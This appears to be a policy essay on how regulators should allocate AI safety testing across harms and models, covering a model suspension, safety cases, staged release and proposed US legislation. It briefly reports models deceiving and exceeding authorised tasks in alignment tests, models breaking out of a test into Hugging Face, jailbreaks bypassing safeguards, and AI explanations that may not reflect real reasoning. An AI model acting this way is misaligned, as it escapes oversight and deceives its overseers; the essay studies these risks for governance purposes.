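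In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also commits to giving the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

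### Which effects did officials weigh?

The government has published little of its reasoning, so the table relies on what it said and did.

| Effect of restricting the models | Public sign that officials weighed it |
|---|---|
| Fewer hostile users who could get past the safeguards | Yes. This was the stated reason. |
| Less risk that a model would reach unauthorised people | Yes. The letter of 26 June mentions "diversion risks". |
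| American defenders losing a tool | Probably, by 26 June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back |
| Allied countries' defenders losing a tool | None found. They were still waiting after 26 June. |
| Users moving to other models | None found |
| Testers and engineers having less time for other harms | None found |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order held back allies' cyber capabilities. The loss to defenders in general is harder to judge. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws that it then fixed in one version of Firefox, which is good evidence that such models help defenders. But the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so defenders who already had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. They went without the newer model's improvements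 for about two or three weeks.

Stan reports that critics argued the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. A ban that short may not have led many companies to change supplier, but a longer ban, or the fear of another, could lead more of them to switch.

The order looks weakest when judged by marginal risk. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic lists could write the same attack demonstration. The government left those models on the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

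Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and Fable 5 is built on the same model. Officials could reasonably have worried that a small hole in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. A short suspension to check might have been justified, since it could be reversed. However, testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. After the suspension, according to Anthropic, researchers at the US testing centre, CAISI, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

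Concern about hacking also changed what staff worked on. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the order, it promised more staff and compute for the government's priorities and a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million a year, had a new set of safeguards to test. The extra work after the order may have been worthwhile, but it came from a dispute about one company's model and one kind of harm. There is no public evidence that anyone considered what the same specialists could have done about pathogens.

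### The model OpenAI shelved

Deciding one model at a time suited OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra much better. In late September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

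OpenAI's decision in this case had several advantages that the June order lacked. Tests had revealed a fault in the model itself, so withholding the model removed the danger, whatever other companies were selling. No hospital or software company had come to rely on the model, and OpenAI could explain its decision by comparing the model with an existing standard.

But even a sound decision of this kind covers only the risk that prompted it. A model that behaves better than its predecessor can still be very useful to an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI released in November, was one of the two that broke into the British institute's hardest simulated network.

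### Why decide on individual models at all?

The best evidence about a model usually comes from testing that model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying system, but their safeguards differ so much that one rule for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. A regulator who looked only at total risk across models could miss a serious fault in one of them.

Deciding on one model at a time also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. The June order came from a named official on a known date, and within two weeks it had drawn an open letter, questions from Congress and a lawsuit. A testing body that moved ten specialists from biological risks to hacking risks might do more harm and attract no attention.

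Most importantly, somebody needs the power to stop a dangerous model. Even a well-divided testing budget won't protect the public if a developer can ignore the results. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

That power can also increase the total amount of testing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, study approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may proceed, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines. Firms that face such a veto have a reason to test more, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would demand of themselves. They also want a good reputation with the regulator, since they will need its approval for their next product. The 10 units in the example are therefore not completely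 fixed. A regulator who can refuse a release can make the developer pay for 5 more, although extra money won't quickly produce more specialists.

### Common criteria and precedent

Applying the same criteria to every model would remove the most obvious unfairness of the June order. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four things:

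- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different attack tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion, and officials using the scale might have asked for a fix instead of suspending the model. But that criterion measures marginal risk, so the rising baseline affects it too. The same jailbreak would score lower each year as other models improved, even if it was just as useful to a criminal. Regulators could reduce this problem by also scoring each jailbreak against the tools available on a fixed date. If the gap between the two scores grew, they could see that small increases in risk had added up.

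The scale covers only jailbreaks, and its description of attack tasks fits hacking best. A developer can use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not whether to work on jailbreaks or on better biology tests.

Criteria leave room for interpretation, and courts handle this by building up precedent. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents describing how their models should behave, but these often leave hard cases open. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that AI companies set up their own courts. Users could flag a response they thought broke the rules. An AI system would sort the complaints, and five to seven full-time staff would choose the few that raised new questions, invite outside comments, and publish a reasoned decision. Developers would train later models on these decisions, and models could consult them when a similar case came up.

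Darmon and Reed think a ruling about a model's character would have much wider effects than a ruling by Meta's Oversight Board, because a model can learn a general principle from a few good examples. The board reviews Meta's decisions about social media posts. It decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and each ruling applied only to nearly identical posts.

The proposed courts would rule on how models behave, not on whether companies may release them. Officials who make release decisions could still publish their reasons, as the courts would. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so other developers could not learn from it what to avoid. If he had explained which ability worried the government and how it compared with the same ability in other models, officials making the next decision could have followed or rejected his reasoning.

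Precedent would probably work less well for decisions about releases than for decisions about model behaviour. Users can supply thousands of disputed responses, but there are only a few frontier releases, and a ruling about one model's abilities may be out of date within months. Precedent could also worsen the rising baseline if each developer cited the last approved model as proof that its own slightly riskier one was acceptable. A court inside the company would have a stronger conflict of interest too, because refusing a release could cost the company far more than correcting a model's answer.

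### Safety cases with a shared limit

A safety case could make a developer explain how a model's risk fits into the total. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise.

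In one illustration, the developer has to show that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year. With a limit that strict, the combined risk from many systems hardly matters, because twenty systems at the limit would together have a chance of about 2 in a million a year. But compliance is hard to prove, since no existing test can measure a yearly probability that small. A looser limit would be easier to check, but then the combined risk would matter again.

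Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as an assessment of one system, whereas a company's safety framework covers all its frontier systems. A regulator could connect the two by setting a risk limit for all models together and requiring each safety case to say how much of it the model would use. If the limit is a 1% chance of disaster per year and the first developer's model uses 0.6 percentage points, only 0.4 are left for everyone else, including a later model that might be far more useful. The limit controls the accumulated risk, but the outcome again depends on the order in which models are assessed. To do better, the regulator would have to divide the limit among developers in advance, which is an allocation problem.

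A safety case can also expire. In the illustration, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and must write a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. Regulators could extend this rule to changes elsewhere, such as a rival's release that gives criminals a skill they lacked. But one important release could then reopen the safety cases of a dozen other models in the same week.

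Regulators would need many more reviewers for that. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in August 2026. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and that critics think they can give false assurance.

### Limited release before wide release

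Another fix is to release an AI system to a small group first and decide later whether to release it to everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model to explain when this is the best policy. In the model, nobody knows how much harm an AI system will do to people other than its users. The developer bears little or none of that harm and expects less of it than the regulator does.

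Taxes don't solve the problem, because a developer who thinks its system is safe expects to pay very little tax on actual harm and so won't be deterred by it. The regulator could correct for this with a tax set in advance, but only if it knew what the developer believed, and the developer would have a reason to lie. The regulator can avoid this by controlling the release directly, either allowing the system or requiring a limited trial and using the results to decide on wide release.

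Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 10 units a year but has a 30% chance of also causing 50 units of harm. Its expected harm is 15 units, so a regulator who had to make a final decision today would refuse it. If a trial with 1% of users would reveal whether the system is harmful, the regulator could run the trial at an expected net loss of about 0.05 units, then release the system in the 70% of cases in which it is safe. That option is worth an average of 7 units a year. If the trial gave a clear answer only half the time, it would still be worth 3.5 units.

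These benefits depend on being able to withdraw the system. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. That may be true of fraud, but a single user could cause a pandemic. Trusted partners are also a poor sample of future users, because they won't behave like criminals. A limited release therefore also needs expert red teaming.

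Limited release deals directly with one cross-risk effect by giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic used it for this purpose with Mythos, and the US government returned to it on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

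Someone then has to choose the partners. The list of 26 June favoured American organisations, though a foreign bank with weaker defences may have needed the AI model more. The economic model doesn't help with that choice because it treats all households as identical. It also includes only one developer, so it can't show how to divide testers between two simultaneous trials.

### Evidence from drug approval

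The FDA has decided on medicines one at a time for decades, and researchers have studied what happens when its reviewers are short of time. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the agency aims to finish each review by a deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

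These estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The plausible range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times. FDA staff disputed the finding in the same journal later that year, arguing that the data had errors, and the researchers defended their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence suggested that deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion.

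The studies can't establish whether the deadline caused the problems. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge, and those drugs might have caused more trouble anyway. Still, the result should worry a body that has 30 days or less with each AI model. A strict time limit for each model is the simplest way to stop the first model to arrive from using up the budget, but it could lead to hurried decisions at the end. A testing body could instead extend the limit when early results are worrying, and reserve some capacity for those extensions.

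Drug regulators often approve a medicine on condition that the company studies it further. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. An AI regulator that staged releases, allowing a limited release in return for later tests, could easily end up with a wide release and no tests. It would be safer to make permission expire unless the developer produces the results.

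### What transfers from drugs to AI?

Carpenter and Ezell think an effective approval system for AI may not yet be possible. Drug approval works partly because a medicine is a well-defined product. Its maker is easy to identify, and regulators can see that trials are taking place. Regulators also know many of the likely side effects, such as liver damage, and can estimate how common each one is from data on large numbers of patients.

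A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval, which may create a different risk. Nobody has good probability estimates for the worst harms, and testers may not have thought of some harms at all. A model can also affect people in countries that never approved it. These problems make a single model hard to judge, even before regulators consider how it interacts with other models.

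AI meets some of the conditions for approval regulation. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they need so much compute that regulators could detect large training runs. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting and testing duties and add a veto as the tests improve. This gradual approach would be poorly suited to a catastrophe that left regulators no chance to learn from it.

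An AI model can also cause harm before its developer asks to release it, whereas a failed medicine can usually sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Someone may steal the model, or it may get out of a test, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should approve some large training runs as well as releases. Regulators would then have to decide on those runs before there was a finished model to test.

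## Who should make the allocation, and how can it be reviewed?

A public agency that oversees every leading developer and covers every type of harm is probably best placed to divide testing effort, because a company, a private evaluator or an official deciding on one release deals with only part of what the division affects. The agency should publish its plan, and outsiders should check each year what its tests found and missed. Judges can't divide the effort themselves, but they can enforce duties that a legislature places on the agency, such as a duty to explain the plan.

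Fuller recommended managerial direction or contract for problems like this one. An agency that plans its own testing uses managerial direction, while a company that hires a private evaluator uses a contract. The table compares four designs, which a government could combine.

| Design | What the people in charge can see | Who divides the effort | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with a periodic testing plan | All harms, and every developer that gives access | The agency's managers | The plan goes out of date, or politicians interfere |
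| Regulation of the whole company | Everything one developer does, including work on unreleased models | Mostly the developer, within the regulator's rules | Nobody compares one company with another |
| Private regulators or accredited evaluators | The companies they work for | The private bodies, within goals set by government | They go easy on the companies that pay them |
| Evaluators inside companies | One developer's models, staff and records, often before release | Whoever sends the evaluators | They grow too close to their hosts |

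### An agency with a testing plan

Only someone who controls the whole budget can apply the equal-marginal-value rule to it. An agency with that control can move a day of testing from biology to cyberattacks, pay once for software that several teams will use, and keep a common reserve. It can also compare developers and notice, for example, that its testers have examined eight companies' models for hacking but only two companies' models for help with pathogens.

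Political pressure is particularly dangerous for this design. Staff at the American testing centre already report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A politician who persuades the agency not to run a test is harder to expose than one who suppresses a bad result, because there is no result to leak.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. In its example, the rules cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Many earlier proposals relied on the compute used to train a model, which is a worse guide to danger than it used to be. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly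 have fallen below the compute threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a very capable AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its tests, yet together they could be dangerous. Hundreds of small models working together could also be more dangerous than any one of them. And a developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, which no test of a finished model would reveal.

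A regulator that oversees companies can ask how a developer divides its own safety work. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to work on cyber safeguards. An official reviewing the model would ask whether those safeguards worked, while one reviewing the company could also ask what the other teams had stopped doing.

Company-wide rules also fit a periodic plan better. Companies change their models so often that it is hard to define a "new" one, so Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring developers to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found and how they tested for them, and to report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous property, because developers would have a reason not to look for one. A testing plan could create the same problem if every worrying result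 led to a long delay.

A developer might try to avoid the spending limit by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat linked firms as one in banking, employment and bankruptcy law, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be easy to spot. Companies behind the frontier are a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to concentrate the government's scarce expertise on the largest firms, and admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller ones. This has already happened with fraud, since criminals can use cheap models.

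Even if each company is regulated well, someone still has to decide how to divide public testers among them. Every developer might have a sensible reason to spend half its testing effort on cyberattacks, but the industry as a whole could then neglect pathogens. Developers' reports are therefore most useful as evidence for an agency's plan.

### Private regulators and accredited evaluators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a market in private regulators. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private firms that can show they achieve it. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of those firms. Hadfield and Clark think governments can't write technical rules quickly enough, and that industry standards bodies shouldn't make decisions about values that belong to elected governments.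 Their proposal leaves those decisions to government and lets private regulators compete to find the best methods. Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

The design suits harms that governments can count. If one private regulator's banks approve twice as many fraudulent payments as another's, officials can take away its licence. Rare disasters give officials much less evidence. Suppose one regulator's companies have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a better regulator's have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the worse regulator still has a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the better one. If the worse regulator were cheaper, companies could choose it for years before anyone could prove that it allowed ten times the risk.

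Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a voluntary version of the proposal, in which developers can choose to be overseen by one of several government-authorised private bodies. Those that do are protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives developers a reason to join, but it leaves some victims of misuse with nobody to sue.

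*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor who wrote a harsh report would then be as likely as any other to get the next job. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so an auditor who depends on being chosen has a strong incentive to avoid losing any of them as a client.

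The clearinghouse could also help carry out a testing plan. If it controlled the assignments, it could send the few available biologists to the models most likely to need them. The Federation's proposal is partly a response to Supreme Court rulings that the Federation says have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it could face political pressure too. The voluntary fee is another weakness, because a developer that disliked the results could stop paying.

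American developers have little time to wait for such a system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The companies will choose their own auditors unless the government also controls that choice.

### Evaluators inside companies

A bill, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Testing that early could help prevent incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluators could also start preparing tests before a model was finished, instead of waiting for a few days of access at the end.

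At $10,000 a month per evaluator, placing five evaluators at each of eight companies would cost $4.8 million a year, nearly half the American centre's budget. The evaluators would also spend every day with people whose cooperation they needed, and might become too sympathetic to them. Moving evaluators to another company every year or two would reduce that risk, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

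An evaluator at one company can't judge whether another company's model needs their time more. The agency would have to collect results from all eight teams and be able to move people between them. A law requiring five evaluators at every company would prevent the agency from moving them.

### One way to combine them

In the procedure below, the agency controls the plan and draws on the other designs for information and testers. The example uses invented numbers and assumes an agency with 1,000 days of specialist time a year.

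1. **Set the weights.** Elected officials, advised by a citizens' panel, decide how much each kind of harm matters and publish their answer.
2. **Publish a plan.** Specialists estimate how likely each harm is and how well the tests work, then divide the year: 300 days for cyberattack, 250 for biological and chemical misuse, 200 for loss of control, 60 for fraud and manipulation, 40 for discrimination and 150 in reserve. Each share covers building tests as well as running them. The public can comment on a draft.
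3. **Move effort when the evidence changes.** The director can move up to 50 days in response to a new result or incident. A larger move needs the approval of a board, which must publish its reasons and name the work that will lose the time.
4. **Decide on each model under the plan.** Every frontier model gets a standard amount of testing. Officials can extend it from the reserve, but can't take time from another harm without the board's approval. Each release decision includes a short note listing the tests that nobody ran and any extra days used.
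5. **Audit the results.** Once a year, outsiders check what the tests found, whether anyone acted on the findings, and which later incidents the tests should have predicted.

Suppose that in March a model completes the hardest cyberattack simulation, and the cyber team asks for 120 days to build a harder one. The director provides 50 days from the reserve. The board compares the request with what other teams could do with the time, then approves the other 70, leaving 30 in reserve. In September, a different model does unexpectedly well in biology, and testing it further takes another 20 days. That leaves only 10 days in reserve, so if a new danger appears in October, the board will have to decide publicly whose work to cut.

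Some dangers never cause an incident, so auditors could also ask other researchers to train models with a known dangerous ability and see whether the testers find it. Suppose the testers spend 20 days on each of ten such models and find the ability in six. If returns diminish as in the earlier formula, another 20 days per model would raise the detection rate from 60% to 84%. But six out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, so the agency would need several years of results before relying on the estimate. An ability that researchers add deliberately may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

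The procedure has other weaknesses. Publishing the shares could show a criminal which harms get little attention, although a figure such as "60 days on fraud and manipulation" reveals very little about which methods would work. The 40 days for discrimination may be too few to build a useful test. The panel, the board and the audit also take specialists' time, and at 50 days a year they would take more than all the testing for discrimination. A director could avoid the board by describing one large move as several small ones. The plan also assumes the agency can get access to the models, which in Britain and the United States depends on the companies' goodwill.

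### What courts will review

American judges usually leave decisions about scarce resources to the agency. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for lethal injection. The agency refused. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they can't review a decision not to enforce the law, partly because an agency has to decide whether its resources are better spent on one violation or another. Congress can overcome the presumption by setting priorities in the statute. The Court left open what judges should do if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it had in effect abandoned its duties.

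*Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) is closer to a dispute over a testing budget. The Indian Health Service ended a treatment programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest to use the resources for a nationwide programme. Congress had given the agency a lump sum, and no law required it to spend any of the money on the regional programme. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review the choice and that the agency did not have to invite public comments before making it.

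Under these rulings, fraud victims who sued the American testing centre for doing no fraud tests would probably lose, unless a statute required such tests. They could still bring a constitutional claim, for example that the decision discriminated by race.

English judges reached a similar result in *R v Cambridge Health Authority, ex parte B* (1995). The authority had refused to pay for further treatment for a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia, which would have cost about £75,000 and had a poor chance of success. In the High Court, Mr Justice Laws told the authority to reconsider. He said it had to explain the priorities that had led it to refuse, and not just "toll the bell of tight resources". The Court of Appeal overturned his ruling the same day. Sir Thomas Bingham said a court could not judge how best to spend a limited budget for the greatest number of patients.

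Laws left the division of the health budget to the authority. His order would have let it refuse again, as long as it explained what else the money was for. This kind of review suits a testing plan because an agency that has to write down its reasons may discover that it has no good reason for some choices, for example that it gave discrimination no testing days only because nobody on staff had ever worked on it.

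Judges have required such explanations in other cases. In 1999, the English Court of Appeal overturned a health authority's refusal to fund gender reassignment surgery for three patients. The authority was allowed to give the treatment a low priority, but its policy left no real room for exceptions. Caputo uses the US case *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) to show how judges can check an agency's reasons without deciding the technical question themselves. The agency doubted that automatic seat belts would do much good, so it scrapped a rule requiring cars to have either those or airbags. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

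*State Farm* concerned a formal rule, so it doesn't remove the obstacle in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. Congress would have to write the agency's duties into law before courts could review a testing budget in this way. It could require the agency to publish a plan, consider every harm on a list, respond to serious comments and explain any large change. A judge could then decide whether the agency had met those duties, which is a question between two parties. Fraud victims who won would get a new decision with better reasons, but they might not get any more testing.

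Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A judge could therefore decide whether a wave of small frauds counts as a "catastrophic risk", but would probably still let the agency decide how many days of testing to spend on it.

Litigation takes time, and if a court suspended the plan for six months, testers could miss several models. The plan should therefore normally stay in force while the agency rewrites its explanation.

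### Could an AI system divide the effort?

Caputo's proposal would let an AI system divide a company's red-teaming effort. He thinks the system may be better than people at combining huge amounts of data about where risks come from, and less attached to old beliefs about those risks. It would give reasons for its choices and need human approval for very large shifts. These safeguards come from administrative law, which already deals with officials who know more than the legislators and judges overseeing them.

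When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. For a public testing plan, people could provide that principle by setting the weight for each harm. The AI system would estimate how well the tests work, calculate the shares and suggest changes as results arrived. Caputo would leave some very important questions to people, or at least have people supervise them closely. He also wants the system to take account of public comments, as American agencies usually must when they make rules.

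The arithmetic is the easiest part to delegate because a spreadsheet can already do it. An AI system would be more useful for reading thousands of test logs and noticing, for example, that three biology tests failed because of the same software bug.

American agencies have to give their true reasons for a decision and can't invent better ones later. An AI system's explanations are harder to rely on because it can produce a convincing reason that had no influence on its choice. Caputo hopes that examining a system's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually give people more assurance than they have with human officials. But models can solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, so an agency can't assume it has that assurance yet.

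The approval rule should also account for small shifts that add up. Suppose a person must approve any shift of more than 5% of the budget, and the system moves 4% of the budget from biology to cyberattack every month. After five months, biology's share will have fallen from 25% to 5% without anyone approving it. The agency can prevent this by measuring every shift against the last plan that a person approved.

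Using an AI system to allocate testing also creates a conflict of interest, because the best systems come from the companies being examined. A developer's model might determine how much testing that developer's next model gets. An agency could generate plans with several developers' systems and investigate where the plans differ. It could also have the AI system propose allocations for a year while people continued to decide, then use the audit to see whether the system's or the people's choices would have found more problems. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and doesn't report any trial of this kind.

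### The American bills and Amodei's plan

Three bills in the US Congress would create a new regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bills differ in who would control what testers look for.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set safety standards and its own evaluators would do the testing, so the agency would directly control priorities. Taxpayers would presumably fund the evaluators unless the law charged developers a fee. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but no testing budget.

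The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. Those organisations would probably run whatever tests the regulator wanted to see before giving approval, so the regulator would indirectly control much of the allocation.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the most detailed account of how it might work. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that version and led it with Representative Lori Trahan, who has since put forward a revised bill without him. In the July text, Congress defines the catastrophic risks. Verifiers propose their own tests and methods, and an official at the Commerce Department decides whether these are good enough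 for a licence. Expert panels on particular risks can advise the official. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* praises this arrangement for using the industry's specialists instead of fixing technical standards in law.

Under the July text, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. It can also lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. These rules give verifiers good reason to keep their tests up to date, but they could also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, leaving developers to guess which ones matter.

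Large developers would have to hire another outside firm each year to check that they were following their own safety plans, and could pay the firm themselves. Neither the developer nor the firm could have a financial interest in the other. An earlier draft, from June, would have provided much more public money. The federal testing centre would have received $300 million over three years to evaluate models, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward*. That is $100 million a year, ten times the centre's present budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for doing too little to set up the office that would carry it out.

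Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. If developers write the risk assessments, they will strongly influence what the testers examine.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). That rule would stop a company from withholding the fee after a bad report, but it wouldn't by itself stop the company from hiring a different evaluator the next year.

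### Capture, secrecy and harms without a lobby

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. It can begin before the regulator exists, if companies help write the law. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) thinks Anthropic's business interests shaped its draft bill. Legislators need to learn some of what companies know about AI, but they can ask for that information without letting a company choose which harms count.

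A levy on all frontier developers would make testers less dependent on any one of them. At its rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would pay about $22 million a year under a 0.1% levy on compute and infrastructure, more than twice the American centre's budget. The money should go into one pool that the agency divides according to its plan. If companies could choose which tests their money paid for, they would probably prefer tests that also improved their products.

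The auditors also need oversight. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the GAO, Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI industry.

Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to notice. An agency could immediately publish the share of testing days given to each harm, then summarize the results once developers had fixed any flaws. Auditors with security clearance could examine the rest, including test questions and trade secrets. They should also check what the agency kept secret and why, since embarrassing results can be hard to distinguish from results that are dangerous to publish.

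Some harms have few powerful advocates. Security agencies and software companies will argue for cyber testing, but someone who never hears back about a job may not know that an AI system rejected the application. The definition of catastrophic risk in the July FRONTIER text shows how a testing plan can overlook such people. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A hundred thousand separate frauds of $20,000 each would not qualify, although the victims would lose $2 billion in total. Wrongful job rejections would not count unless they led to such an incident.

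Ball would let private oversight bodies cover discrimination if legislators wanted them to, but would then protect developers from the corresponding civil rights claims. That would be a poor trade for people who suffer discrimination, because a lawsuit may be their only way to get their case examined.

A legislature could instead reserve a small share of testing for these harms and appoint an official to argue for that testing when the agency drafts its plan. The official would need enough money to commission research, because victims who don't know what happened to them can't supply the evidence. If the research showed that pre-release tests were useless for a particular harm, the official should be able to move that harm's share to the authorities that inspect employers and banks.
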